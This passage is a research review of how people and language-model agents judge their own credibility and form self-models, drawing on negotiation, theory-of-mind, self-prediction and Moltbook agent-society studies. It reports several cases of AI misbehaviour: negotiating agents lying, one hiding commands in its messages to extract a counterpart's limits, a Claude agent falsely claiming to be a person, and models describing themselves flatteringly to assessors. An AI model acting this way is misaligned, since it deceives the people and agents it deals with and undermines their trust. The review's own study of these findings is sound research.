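*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), a larger study, tested for the same effect outside the laboratory by surveying 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assigned sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides already disagreed about the facts. On average, debaters gave a claim a probability 7.2 percentage points higher if it helped their side than if it helped their opponents. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the other debates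 on the same motion. These gaps were much the same after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not eliminate them. Donations to related charities showed no clear effect. Averaged over all the outcomes, including donations, the bias was about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies.

The debaters had persuaded themselves of a position, which is different from acquiring a flattering view of themselves. The question about confidence excluded each debater's own debate so that it would not measure faith in their own ability. The bias may have been a side effect of preparation. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters collected more arguments for their own side. The debaters may have failed to allow for this when judging the facts. But the bias may also have been useful, because debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned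 side scored higher.

The credibility models suggest a limit to the benefits of self-deception. If an adviser's sincere forecasts keep turning out wrong, his client will stop listening to him, even if she never thinks he is a liar. The Munich contestants met each employer once and said one sentence that the employer could not check. I expect self-deception to help much less among people who know each other well, as our ancestors usually did.

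The contestants did not need a metaperception to become overconfident either. They changed their estimates before meeting any employers, when no employer had yet formed an opinion of them.

### Warmth, lies and better bargaining

Language-model negotiators also need others to accept what they say, and researchers can compare thousands of them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease or a job. Afterwards, the agents rated the impression their counterparts had made on them.

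Agents with warmer instructions made better impressions and reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, this earned them more points overall, although they earned fewer per deal. Agents with more dominant instructions earned more per deal. The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made its counterparts reveal what they would accept. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it made.

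The overall winner reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and made a better impression than 97% of agents. Its instructions were to prepare by analysing its role, the items, the price, the other side and its possible strategies. The analysis of the other side covered that side's priorities and what it might know, but apparently not what it would think of the agent.

So an agent could make a good impression without estimating what impression it was making. The people who wrote its instructions may have done some of the estimating, since they could try several versions and keep the most successful. For the agent, "be friendly" would then have been a ready-made habit, like the experienced job candidate's short answers. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so it may not have caused the extra deals. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other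 ways.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 models, mostly stronger ones, negotiated in exercises from business-school courses. Another language model judged from the transcripts how often each negotiator lied and what reputation it deserved. Negotiators with a reputation one standard deviation better than their opponent's tended to get a share of the gains 1.8 percentage points smaller, and those who lied more by a similar margin tended to get a share 1.9 points larger. Models often lied more when bargaining only over price. For example, o4-mini-high's lie rate was 47% in these negotiations and 6% when there were several issues to settle.

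Sobel's theory would predict this, because the negotiators would not meet again and someone haggling over a price can rarely check whether the other side has a better offer. But the models could have picked up these habits from human bargaining without considering their own credibility, and the judge's opinion of a negotiator may have differed from its opponent's.

*PieArena* also tested a version of each agent with added steps for tracking what the other side wanted and planning each round. These steps helped weaker models most, but they also slightly improved the reputations of some strong ones, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which rose from 0.632 to 0.662. Paying attention to what a counterpart wants may be enough to make a better impression.

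In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version of the market whose deals were honored. In parallel versions, some employees were represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Employees rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

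One agent explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person online. The other agent still agreed to the deal, so this false claim about itself did no obvious harm.

### Facts, labels and promises

In experiments on political persuasion, the content of a message seems to matter more than any estimate of how the speaker comes across. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to include many facts, increased persuasion much more than tailoring messages to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

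A message full of facts may persuade people partly because it makes the speaker seem knowledgeable. If so, perceived credibility still matters, but a model can learn that detailed messages work even if it doesn't represent how credible it seems.

People may not judge messages mainly by their source. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by an AI. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages changed people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the size of that change.

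The people who knew they were playing Cicero, by contrast, were suspicious of it, though knowing may not have been the reason. Trust should matter more in negotiation than in persuasion. A reader can judge an argument for paying student athletes without trusting its author, but the value of a promise to withdraw a fleet depends on what the speaker will do. Negotiators should therefore have more need than persuaders to know how far others trust them.

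### Do agents know how credible they are?

Few studies measure this directly. Li and colleagues asked language models what their partners believed about the models' priorities, but not about the models' honesty. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool that questions agents after every public statement in Mafia, a game of hidden roles. It scores their beliefs about other players' roles, but a player with something to hide also needs to know whether the others suspect it.

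Some researchers do record how much an agent's counterpart trusts it. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a supervising agent updated its trust in another agent after each of 14 tasks, and it ended up trusting the more deceptive models less. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) scores a simulated customer's trust in the agent from 0 to 1. The score falls when the customer catches the agent lying, and a less trusting customer checks more of what the agent says. Unlike the adviser's client, this customer can gradually regain trust. Asking the agent to guess the score after each round would show whether it knew how much the customer trusted it, and whether it became more careful after losing trust.

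Some indirect evidence suggests that agents respond to the risk of exposure. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, a 2026 study of a sustainability game, found that when agents could see one another's past actions, deception was less effective and the kinds of false declaration changed. But an agent could change how it lies because its record is public, without noticing whether anyone has stopped believing it.

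Designers can also build this estimate into an agent. *MultiMind* (2025) describes an agent for Werewolf, another game of hidden roles, that estimates how much each player suspects every other player, including the agent, and uses these estimates to choose statements that will reduce suspicion of it. These estimates resemble the loan-game program's table of opinions, with the agent's own column marked. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), some models of trust instead let a machine estimate how much a person relies on it and act to reduce trust it has not earned.

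Giving an agent such an estimate may not be enough. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five language-model agents negotiate over a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted one another. They identified the saboteur within a few games, but the scores raised the rate of agreement, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents also received instructions on how to use them. An agent might likewise know exactly how much others trusted it but not use that knowledge when negotiating, in which case it would have an accurate metaperception without a self-model.

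## Language models tested on what others believe and on what they know of themselves

A negotiator that misjudges how much its partner trusts it may be bad at modelling its partner, itself, or both. Researchers usually test these two abilities separately in language models. Tests of how well a model understands other minds mostly use short stories.

In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues asked models to judge whether statements about seven stories were true or false, such as a statement that one character believed another wanted a third to know something. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall and better on the most deeply nested statements.

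But such a question can be easier than its wording suggests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched together as the cake went into the fridge, the answer is the fridge, and a model can get this right using only the cake's location.

Now suppose that they see different things, and that those who stay notice each person leaving:

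1. All four watch the cake go into a box. Dan leaves.
2. Amy, Ben and Carol watch it go into the fridge. Carol leaves.
3. Amy and Ben watch it go into a cupboard. Ben leaves.
4. Amy moves it to the oven.

| Question | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | Oven | 4 |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | Cupboard | 3 |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | Fridge | 2 |
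| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? | Box | 1 |

You and colleagues define a question's effective order as

r = |{s₁, …, s_k}|,

where s_j is the latest event that settles the question when it stops after its first *j* names. In other words, it is the number of different events behind the layers. The last question in the table has an effective order of four, but the same question has an effective order of one if everybody watches together.

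A model can still answer correctly in this story by reporting Dan's own belief, because Dan himself thinks the cake is in the box. If he had secretly watched through the window as the cake went into the fridge, the right answer would still be the box, but a model using this shortcut would answer the fridge.

### Fewer layers than the wording suggests

The researchers checked several existing tests this way. In one, Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) had an effective order of four, and 89 had an effective order of one or two. No statement in Street's test had an effective order above three. GPT-4 may have matched adults on that test, but the test was shallower than it appeared.

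HOPTOM, a test that You and colleagues wrote next, has 1,000 questions whose effective order equals the number of nested beliefs. The table shows how often models answered correctly without reasoning first. The average covers GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Nested beliefs | Average of four models | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% |
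| 3 | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 36.0% |

The small rise at the end may come from another shortcut. The deepest belief usually depends on one of the earliest events in the story, so a model that names an early location has a fair chance of being right.

Reasoning helps a great deal. When the models could think before answering, their average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth.

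People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot, they got 33.3% right overall and about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders combined. At fourth order, they did better on questions that allowed shortcuts (41.7%) than on those that did not (6.7%). They could not reread the stories, whereas the models had access to the text, so the pilot does not show that models are better at this than people.

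The models scored higher still with a method called HOPTRACE, in which a model lists each event, who saw it, and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then uses the list to look up the answer. Combined with reasoning, HOPTRACE raised accuracy to 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth. When the researchers supplied correct lists for a set of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. The models' mistakes on those questions therefore came from working out who had seen what.

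HOPTRACE's list serves much the same purpose as the loan-game program's table of opinions. Even a perfect score on HOPTOM would show only that a model can track the beliefs of Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan, because no one in the stories has a belief about the model.

### Putting the model in the story

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) made the model one of the players in a game. Two teams of two watch objects move between containers, and players sometimes leave the room. The model can then give up half a point to tell another player something or ask a question, or it can pass and lose nothing. At the end, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns a point. If the model left the room while its teammate stayed, the contents may have changed, so it should ask.

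Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to answer immediately, recent models were about as good as people at judging whether their teammate needed information, but none of the 28 was much better than chance at judging whether it needed information itself. In a group of more successful models that Ackerman examined further, the average score was 89.3% for judging the teammate's need and 53.2% for judging their own, where guessing would give 50%. The average for judging their own need rose to 91.9% once Ackerman listed what every player knew, so these models could act on their own ignorance when someone pointed it out.

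The failure may have little to do with self-knowledge in the usual sense. A reader can normally assume that a narrator has left out nothing important, but here the model has to remember that it is player A and that the narrator describes only what A could have witnessed. The model seems to apply the rule about absent players to everyone except the player called "you", which makes this a failure of de se representation (representing oneself as oneself).

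Some models overcame this when they could reason first, and matched people on every task. They tended to do better when they called the player "I" instead of "you", but only up to a point. Models that used "I" very often also tended to insist that they knew things.

In this game the model has to track what it knows, but it does not have to predict how anyone else sees it. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games that require this prediction in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In one, the model played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a program played an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The program adapted to what the employee seemed to expect.

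GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Three other models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini, earned much less until the researchers had them predict the employer's choice before each move. GPT-4.1 then did as well as people, and the other two improved, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Groups of players that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making these models less repetitive.

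In rock–paper–scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed people. This is better evidence of recursive modelling, though in de Weerd's simulations, players of this game gained more from remembering an opponent's moves than from representing her beliefs. In either game, as in matching pennies, the only thing the model has to represent about itself is how it is likely to play.

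### Guessing against "AI models like you"

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) claims to have found self-awareness with a simpler game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is about 22, and repeating the same reasoning lowers it to about 15 and eventually to 0.

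Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, telling them that the other players were humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times under each description. Twenty-one models guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, typically 0 under both AI descriptions and 20 against humans. Kim classed these 21 as self-aware and concluded that they consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans.

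A model could produce most of this result without a model of itself, just by believing that AIs are good at this kind of reasoning. On average, a model's median guess fell by 15.6 points when its opponents were AIs instead of humans, but by only another 1.15 points when they were AIs "like you". Twelve models had already reached 0 against AIs and could go no lower, but even among the other nine, the further drop averaged only 2.7 points.

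*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people who chose 0 against language models also did so because they expected the models to choose 0. People can therefore form this expectation without thinking of themselves as AIs. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests another explanation, that a model's training ties a fixed depth of reasoning to each type of game.

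The small extra drop might reflect self-modelling, or the phrase "like you" might suggest cleverer opponents. A better test would have a different right answer for each model, so that a general belief about AIs would not be enough to find it. For example, a model could be told that it is playing against copies of itself that have been told they are playing against humans. GPT-4o typically guessed 22 against humans, so it should guess about 15 against these copies. GPT-4.1-mini typically guessed 12.5, so it should guess about 8.

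Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, falsely told four models that they were playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, both players received 10 points and could put any of them in a shared pot, which grew by 60% before they split it equally. If two copies always act alike, each gets 16 points per round by contributing everything and only 10 by contributing nothing. This would give Meulemans and colleagues' self-predicting agents a reason to cooperate. But when both players were told to prioritise the common good, all four models contributed less, by 0.4 to 2.8 points on average, when playing a supposed copy than when playing "another AI agent".

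The effect also depended heavily on presentation. When the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons, the supposed identity of the opponent changed average contributions by less than 1.3 points under every combination of instructions. The models may have been responding to how the name was presented rather than to any expectation about how a copy would play.

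### Does a model know itself better than others know it?

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack. A job candidate who says she will be nervous at an interview may be right simply because most people are. Her sister, who has watched her for years, may predict it just as well. The candidate has privileged access only if she predicts her own behaviour better than someone with the same outside evidence.

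Researchers can test whether a model predicts itself better than another model can by training both on a record of the first model's behaviour. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) discusses the objection that models are good at predicting any model that resembles them, and a model resembles itself most. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage in modelling themselves because they have the same learned concepts as the model they are predicting. But he does not accept that these experiments show models examining their own processing.

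Later results are less favourable. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found that training improved self-prediction but did not give models a consistent advantage over outsiders. Even strong models can fail to predict themselves on easy cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school arithmetic problem and predicted that a misleading extra sentence would not change their answer. It changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

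Another of their examples suggests that a model can base predictions about itself on what programmers usually do. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that it would use certain built-in functions in a piece of code, because this was the standard approach, but it used them in only one attempt out of five.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this possibility on 12 models and nine kinds of behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model showed each behaviour in different situations, then compared ways of predicting the results. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 would mean that a prediction matched the pattern of differences between situations perfectly.

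| What they used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
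| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

Models that saw the exact questions predicted their own behaviour only slightly better than they predicted other models' (0.27 against 0.25). Similarity between the models doesn't explain the small gap, because on some tests nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models predict their own behaviour mostly by applying a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

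*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the other side. In that study, a model's explanations of its own answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, so a private chain of reasoning cannot fully account for it.

The two findings may be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar point out that whatever produces a single answer is present in the model while it answers, but no single calculation contains how often it gives in to users. A model might therefore explain a particular answer better than an outsider could, and still be no better at describing its own character, which it would need to know to predict its reputation as a negotiator.

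### Traits that researchers put there

Researchers can train a model to have an unusual trait and test whether it can describe it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices or insecure code. None of the examples described the behaviour as risky, but the models later described themselves accurately. The same year Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a decision in randomly chosen proportions, and the models could report those proportions fairly well. Because the proportions were random, the models could not have worked them out from a general theory of AI assistants.

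This is good evidence that a model can acquire specific information about itself, but the model may have stored that information during training instead of observing its own decisions. Teaching self-knowledge is also difficult in practice. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

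Other experiments test whether a model can monitor its own processing. Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to the activity of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best model detected one in about a fifth of trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model might detect only that something is odd. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt instead of by altering its internal activity. Four openly available models often reported tampering on these trials too. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

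Singh and colleagues also challenge *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026), which argues that models may monitor their own beliefs. The evidence was that a model could partly predict how strongly it would hold on to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when a text named Rome instead. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only pairs of words such as "France" and "Rome". It predicted the results for Llama 3-70B slightly better than the model did, so the model could have made its predictions without drawing on its own beliefs.

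Singh and colleagues set a high standard for introspection, requiring a model to represent its own internal states as such. They accept that self-interpretation of the kind Carruthers describes would not meet this standard. A self-model in the broad sense doesn't have to meet it. A language model would have such a self-model if it inferred its habits from old transcripts and used what it learned.

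Models can also learn to report internal facts that don't appear in any transcript. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions such as which of their specialised subnetworks was most active when they processed a particular word. One model had 256 of these subnetworks in each layer. The models learned to do this without losing other abilities. They needed training for it, but they did not need to deal with other minds.

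### Making a good impression on a questionnaire

In 2024 Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave language models a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many questions the models saw at once. Seeing more questions gave a model more evidence that it was taking a personality test, and it described itself more favourably, for example as more extraverted and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

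Blandfort and Pawar found a similar bias in newer models. The models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and higher scores for ability. Asking about AI agents in general removed much of this bias and gave predictions that were at least as accurate.

A model could produce this pattern by adjusting its answers to impress an assessor, as a job candidate might. It could also have learned the pattern from human text without representing an assessor at all, because people often answer personality tests flatteringly. Telling the model that the assessor needs someone quiet and solitary for a lighthouse job would help distinguish these explanations, since a model trying to impress the assessor should then describe itself as less extraverted.

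### Do the two abilities go together?

If Carruthers's account of people also applied to language models, the models that understood others best would also know themselves best. Ackerman found no such link among models that answered immediately. Their scores for recognising their own ignorance did not correlate with their scores on any other task, and were not higher in more capable models. The separation between the two abilities was much less clear when models could reason before answering.

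That change might come from reasoning in general. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models handled altered versions of familiar tests better. They attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of theory of mind. Greater reliability would help a model keep track of both its own position in a game and its teammate's.

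Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of larger and smaller models also suggests that one ability can improve without the other. Where the larger models improved, they seemed to understand AI assistants in general better, but they did not predict themselves any more accurately relative to others. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor and regulate their own thinking, leaves the connection with theory of mind to future work.

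In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues found directions in language models' internal activity that indicated whether a belief was true from a character's point of view, and others that indicated whether it was true from the model's own. Altering this activity strongly changed how well the models answered questions about characters' beliefs. But the model's "own" point of view was that of a reader who knows everything that has happened in the story. The experiment therefore shows that models can keep their own representation of the facts separate from a character's, but it did not examine what the models knew about their own behaviour.

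## Self-descriptions in societies of language-model agents

Most tests of self-prediction examine a model on its own. Language-model agents that keep memories and talk to one another for days could also pick up descriptions of themselves from others, as Cooley thought people do.

*Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, is the best-known early experiment with a society of language-model agents, a simulated town of 25 characters. The researchers wrote a paragraph describing each character's job, personality and relationships. A program stored what the character noticed as a list of sentences, and retrieved the recent, important and relevant ones when the language model chose the character's next action. From time to time, the model also drew general conclusions from these memories and added them to the list. Some of these conclusions, called "reflections", were about the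 character itself, such as a student's conclusion that he was devoted to his research.

A character that reflects in this way interprets a record of its own behaviour, much as Carruthers thinks people do. But the paragraph the researchers wrote for the character had already determined much of what it could conclude about itself, so the town was a poor test of whether other characters' views shape a self-description.

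### Agents that start out the same

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) gave their agents no written personalities. Ten agents, all running on the same small model, moved around a 50-by-50 grid. At each step, each agent messaged any others within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation and chose a move. At first the agents differed only in their names and positions.

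The agents soon began to behave differently from one another. Those that had met others stayed put more often. The grid was empty, but some agents wrote about caves, trees and treasure, and these inventions spread among neighbours. Takata and colleagues also gave the agents a 93-question personality test that sorts people into 16 types. Nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start. After 100 steps, the group had five types, none of which had appeared in the first test.

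This is weak evidence that the agents acquired personalities. On the first test they scored near the middle of several scales, so a few different answers could change an agent's type. Each agent also took the test with its latest summary in the prompt, and may have answered differently because of what it had just been writing about. The model's output is partly random, so even agents that never met could come to answer differently. Takata and colleagues report that the differences varied with spatial scale, which suggests that contact mattered. But contact gives an agent new topics to write about as well as other agents' opinions of it.

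### An architecture for rewriting "who I am"

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) proposes a more explicit mechanism, in which each agent has a short description of itself. The description starts as "I am a neutral individual", and the agent regularly rewrites it from its 20 latest memories. The agent also has a table of probabilities for moving between four moods: calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. After acting, it reflects on what happened and adjusts the table.

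In the experiments Liu reports, however, no agent rewrites the text. The main experiment is a numerical simulation without a language model, run 30 times with five agents and 600 steps. Each agent has needs that change at random. It scores how well its current mood suits those needs, and a good match makes it more likely to return to that mood. Agents in the control group calculate the same score but never use it.

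The agents settled into different moods, and the average distance between their records of their own behaviour reached 0.51, compared with 0.13 in the control group. But no agent's actions affected any other agent, so they would have diverged just as much on five separate computers. Liu's plan included a comparison with isolated agents, but the paper does not report one.

Liu then had a hosted language model, DeepSeek-Chat, speak for the agents. Liu prompted it with each agent's main mood, traits and difference from the group average, and instructed it not to contradict them. Over ten runs per condition, the agents' self-descriptions shared 27% of their vocabulary on average, compared with 39% in the control group. This is unsurprising, since the numbers in the control group's prompts were more alike. The prompts also named the experimental condition, and one control agent explained its stability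 by saying that it fitted "the control condition".

The impulsive agent's account of itself resembles human confabulation. The only information in the prompt about step 7 was that the agent's main mood had changed then. The model wrote that whatever happened at that step had "knocked me into this impulsive mode", although the only things that ever happened to the agent were random changes in its needs.

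In group discussions about whether to leave a failing habitat, the least popular agent received 77% of the "least agreed with" votes on average, compared with 33% in the control group. Liu ran only six discussions per condition, all on this topic, and told each agent to stay true to its assigned mood. All interviews and discussions used the same hosted model, and Liu was the only author, so the results need independent replication with other models.

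### Do agents on Moltbook respond to approval?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Agents can post, comment, vote and form communities, while people are only supposed to watch. By mid-February it listed more than 2.6 million registered agents. Researchers have used it to study how agents behave outside a laboratory, and have reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

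In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 148,000 agents over the first month and concluded that the agents respond strongly to social rewards. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% among the most popular agents and about 35% among those of middling popularity.

Much of this difference could be an effect of how many posts each agent wrote. If an agent's most popular post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, the average share that comes after it is

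(n − 1) / 2n.

This gives 33% for an agent with three posts and 49.5% for one with a hundred. The 60% is higher than chance, but this could be because posts were more likely to become popular early in an agent's history, rather than because popularity made the agent post more.

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with their profile texts. The average similarity in meaning between the two fell from 0.345 to 0.256 after an agent's most popular post. But agents drifted away from their profiles over time anyway, and the study had no comparison group of agents without a recent popular post. More than half of the posts in the dataset were automated commands for creating digital tokens, so some agents may have drifted only because they started sending these.

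Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a stricter test. Suppose an agent's poems are popular and its posts about software are not. If it learns from this, its next posts should be more like the poems. The researchers took ten posts at a time, separated the three with the highest scores from the three with the lowest, and calculated

NP = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)].

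Here *d* is the difference in meaning between two sets of posts, "now" is the current ten posts, and "next" is the following ten. NP is positive if the agent moves towards its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. The researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation to see what NP would be if votes made no difference.

The real and shuffled results were almost identical, both centred near zero. Agents' later posts also didn't shift towards posts they had commented on any more than towards other posts from the same day. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents interact without influencing one another.

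The measurements are compatible, because an agent could post more after a success without changing its subject, or move away from its profile without moving towards what others liked. The claim that agents respond strongly to rewards does conflict with the claim that they ignore feedback, and the shuffled comparison makes the second claim more convincing. But this may be weak evidence of how agents would respond to clear feedback. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of posts received no upvotes, so many of the "popular" posts may have been barely more popular than the rest.

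The evidence on norms is similarly mixed. Feng and colleagues found recurring types of post in 130 of 189 larger communities, and complaints in about a third of the 886 posts that discussed the token commands. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no sign that agents enforced norms, but they relied heavily on votes as evidence, and agents almost never downvoted anything. Agents may therefore complain about spam without downvoting it. They could also have learned to complain about spam from human forums, and complaining about others doesn't require an agent to consider how others see it.

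### What 2.3% and 97.9% measure

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that agents' profiles and posts share only 2.3% of their vocabulary. They divided the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. This measure gives low scores whenever one text is much longer than the other. If a profile has ten different words and the agent's posts contain 400, including all ten, the score is 2.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure also misses synonyms.

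Feng and colleagues compared meanings instead. They randomly paired profiles with other agents' posts and set a similarity threshold that 5% of these pairs exceeded. When they paired profiles with the agents' own writing, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments exceeded it. Profiles therefore seem to reveal little about what agents write, especially in posts, and this comparison is much better evidence for that than the 2.3%.

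Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile. An agent that called itself a philosopher and wrote only about philosophy would count towards this figure if it posted everything in the "general" community. That community held 63% of all posts, and many agents had a reason to post there, because every example post in Moltbook's instructions used "general". The figure shows that agents rarely chose communities to suit their profiles, but it doesn't show that they rarely wrote about their profile topics.

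### Who wrote the self?

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a program that gives each agent a set of text files, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. The default version of SOUL.md begins with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone," so an agent that posts about becoming someone may be repeating its instructions.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and varied their files and models. Changing only the character file had the largest effect on how much they wrote. Posts and comments averaged 9 words for an agent instructed to speak rarely and 261 for one instructed to explain things. There was only one agent per version, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The agents could not edit their own character files, so other agents could not get them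 to change that part of their self-description.

Moltbook's own instructions also affect how agents behave. Agents regularly download a checklist from the site and follow it. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the checklist did not include checking for replies to their posts until about 1 March, so many agents may never have seen what others thought of their posts before then. After Moltbook limited what new agents could do, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Researchers who see agents change together therefore need to check whether the site has changed its instructions before concluding that the agents influenced one another.

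People may also be behind some of the most striking posts. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), cited by Feng and colleagues, used the timing of posts to separate human-influenced from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the site's viral phenomena.

Even an agent that nobody is directing has learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that become conscious. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found that identity and consciousness were already major themes in 122,438 posts from about the first five days. They ask whether such posts show real reflection or repeat patterns from training. One could check what agents wrote before anyone had replied to them. If they already described themselves as awakening minds, other agents' reactions to them could not be the source of those descriptions.

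### Changing only what others say about an agent

A better test would start with many copies of one agent, all with the same model, instructions and memories. Each copy would receive a few messages from other agents. These would describe some copies as reckless and others as cautious, while the remaining copies would receive the same remarks about a different agent. The experimenter would then ask every copy to describe itself.

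| What shapes the self-description | Copies that hear different remarks about themselves | Copies that hear those remarks about another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Differ no more than copies that hear the same remarks | Same |
| Copying words from the conversation | Describe themselves differently | Also describe themselves differently |
| Others' views of the agent | Describe themselves differently | Describe themselves alike |

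The last row requires de se representation, because the agent has to recognize which remarks are about itself. To find out whether it had acquired a self-model, the experimenter would also need to give it a new task, such as choosing between a safe and a risky investment, and check whether the new description affected its choice. If it called itself reckless but invested as before, it would have learned only what to say about itself.

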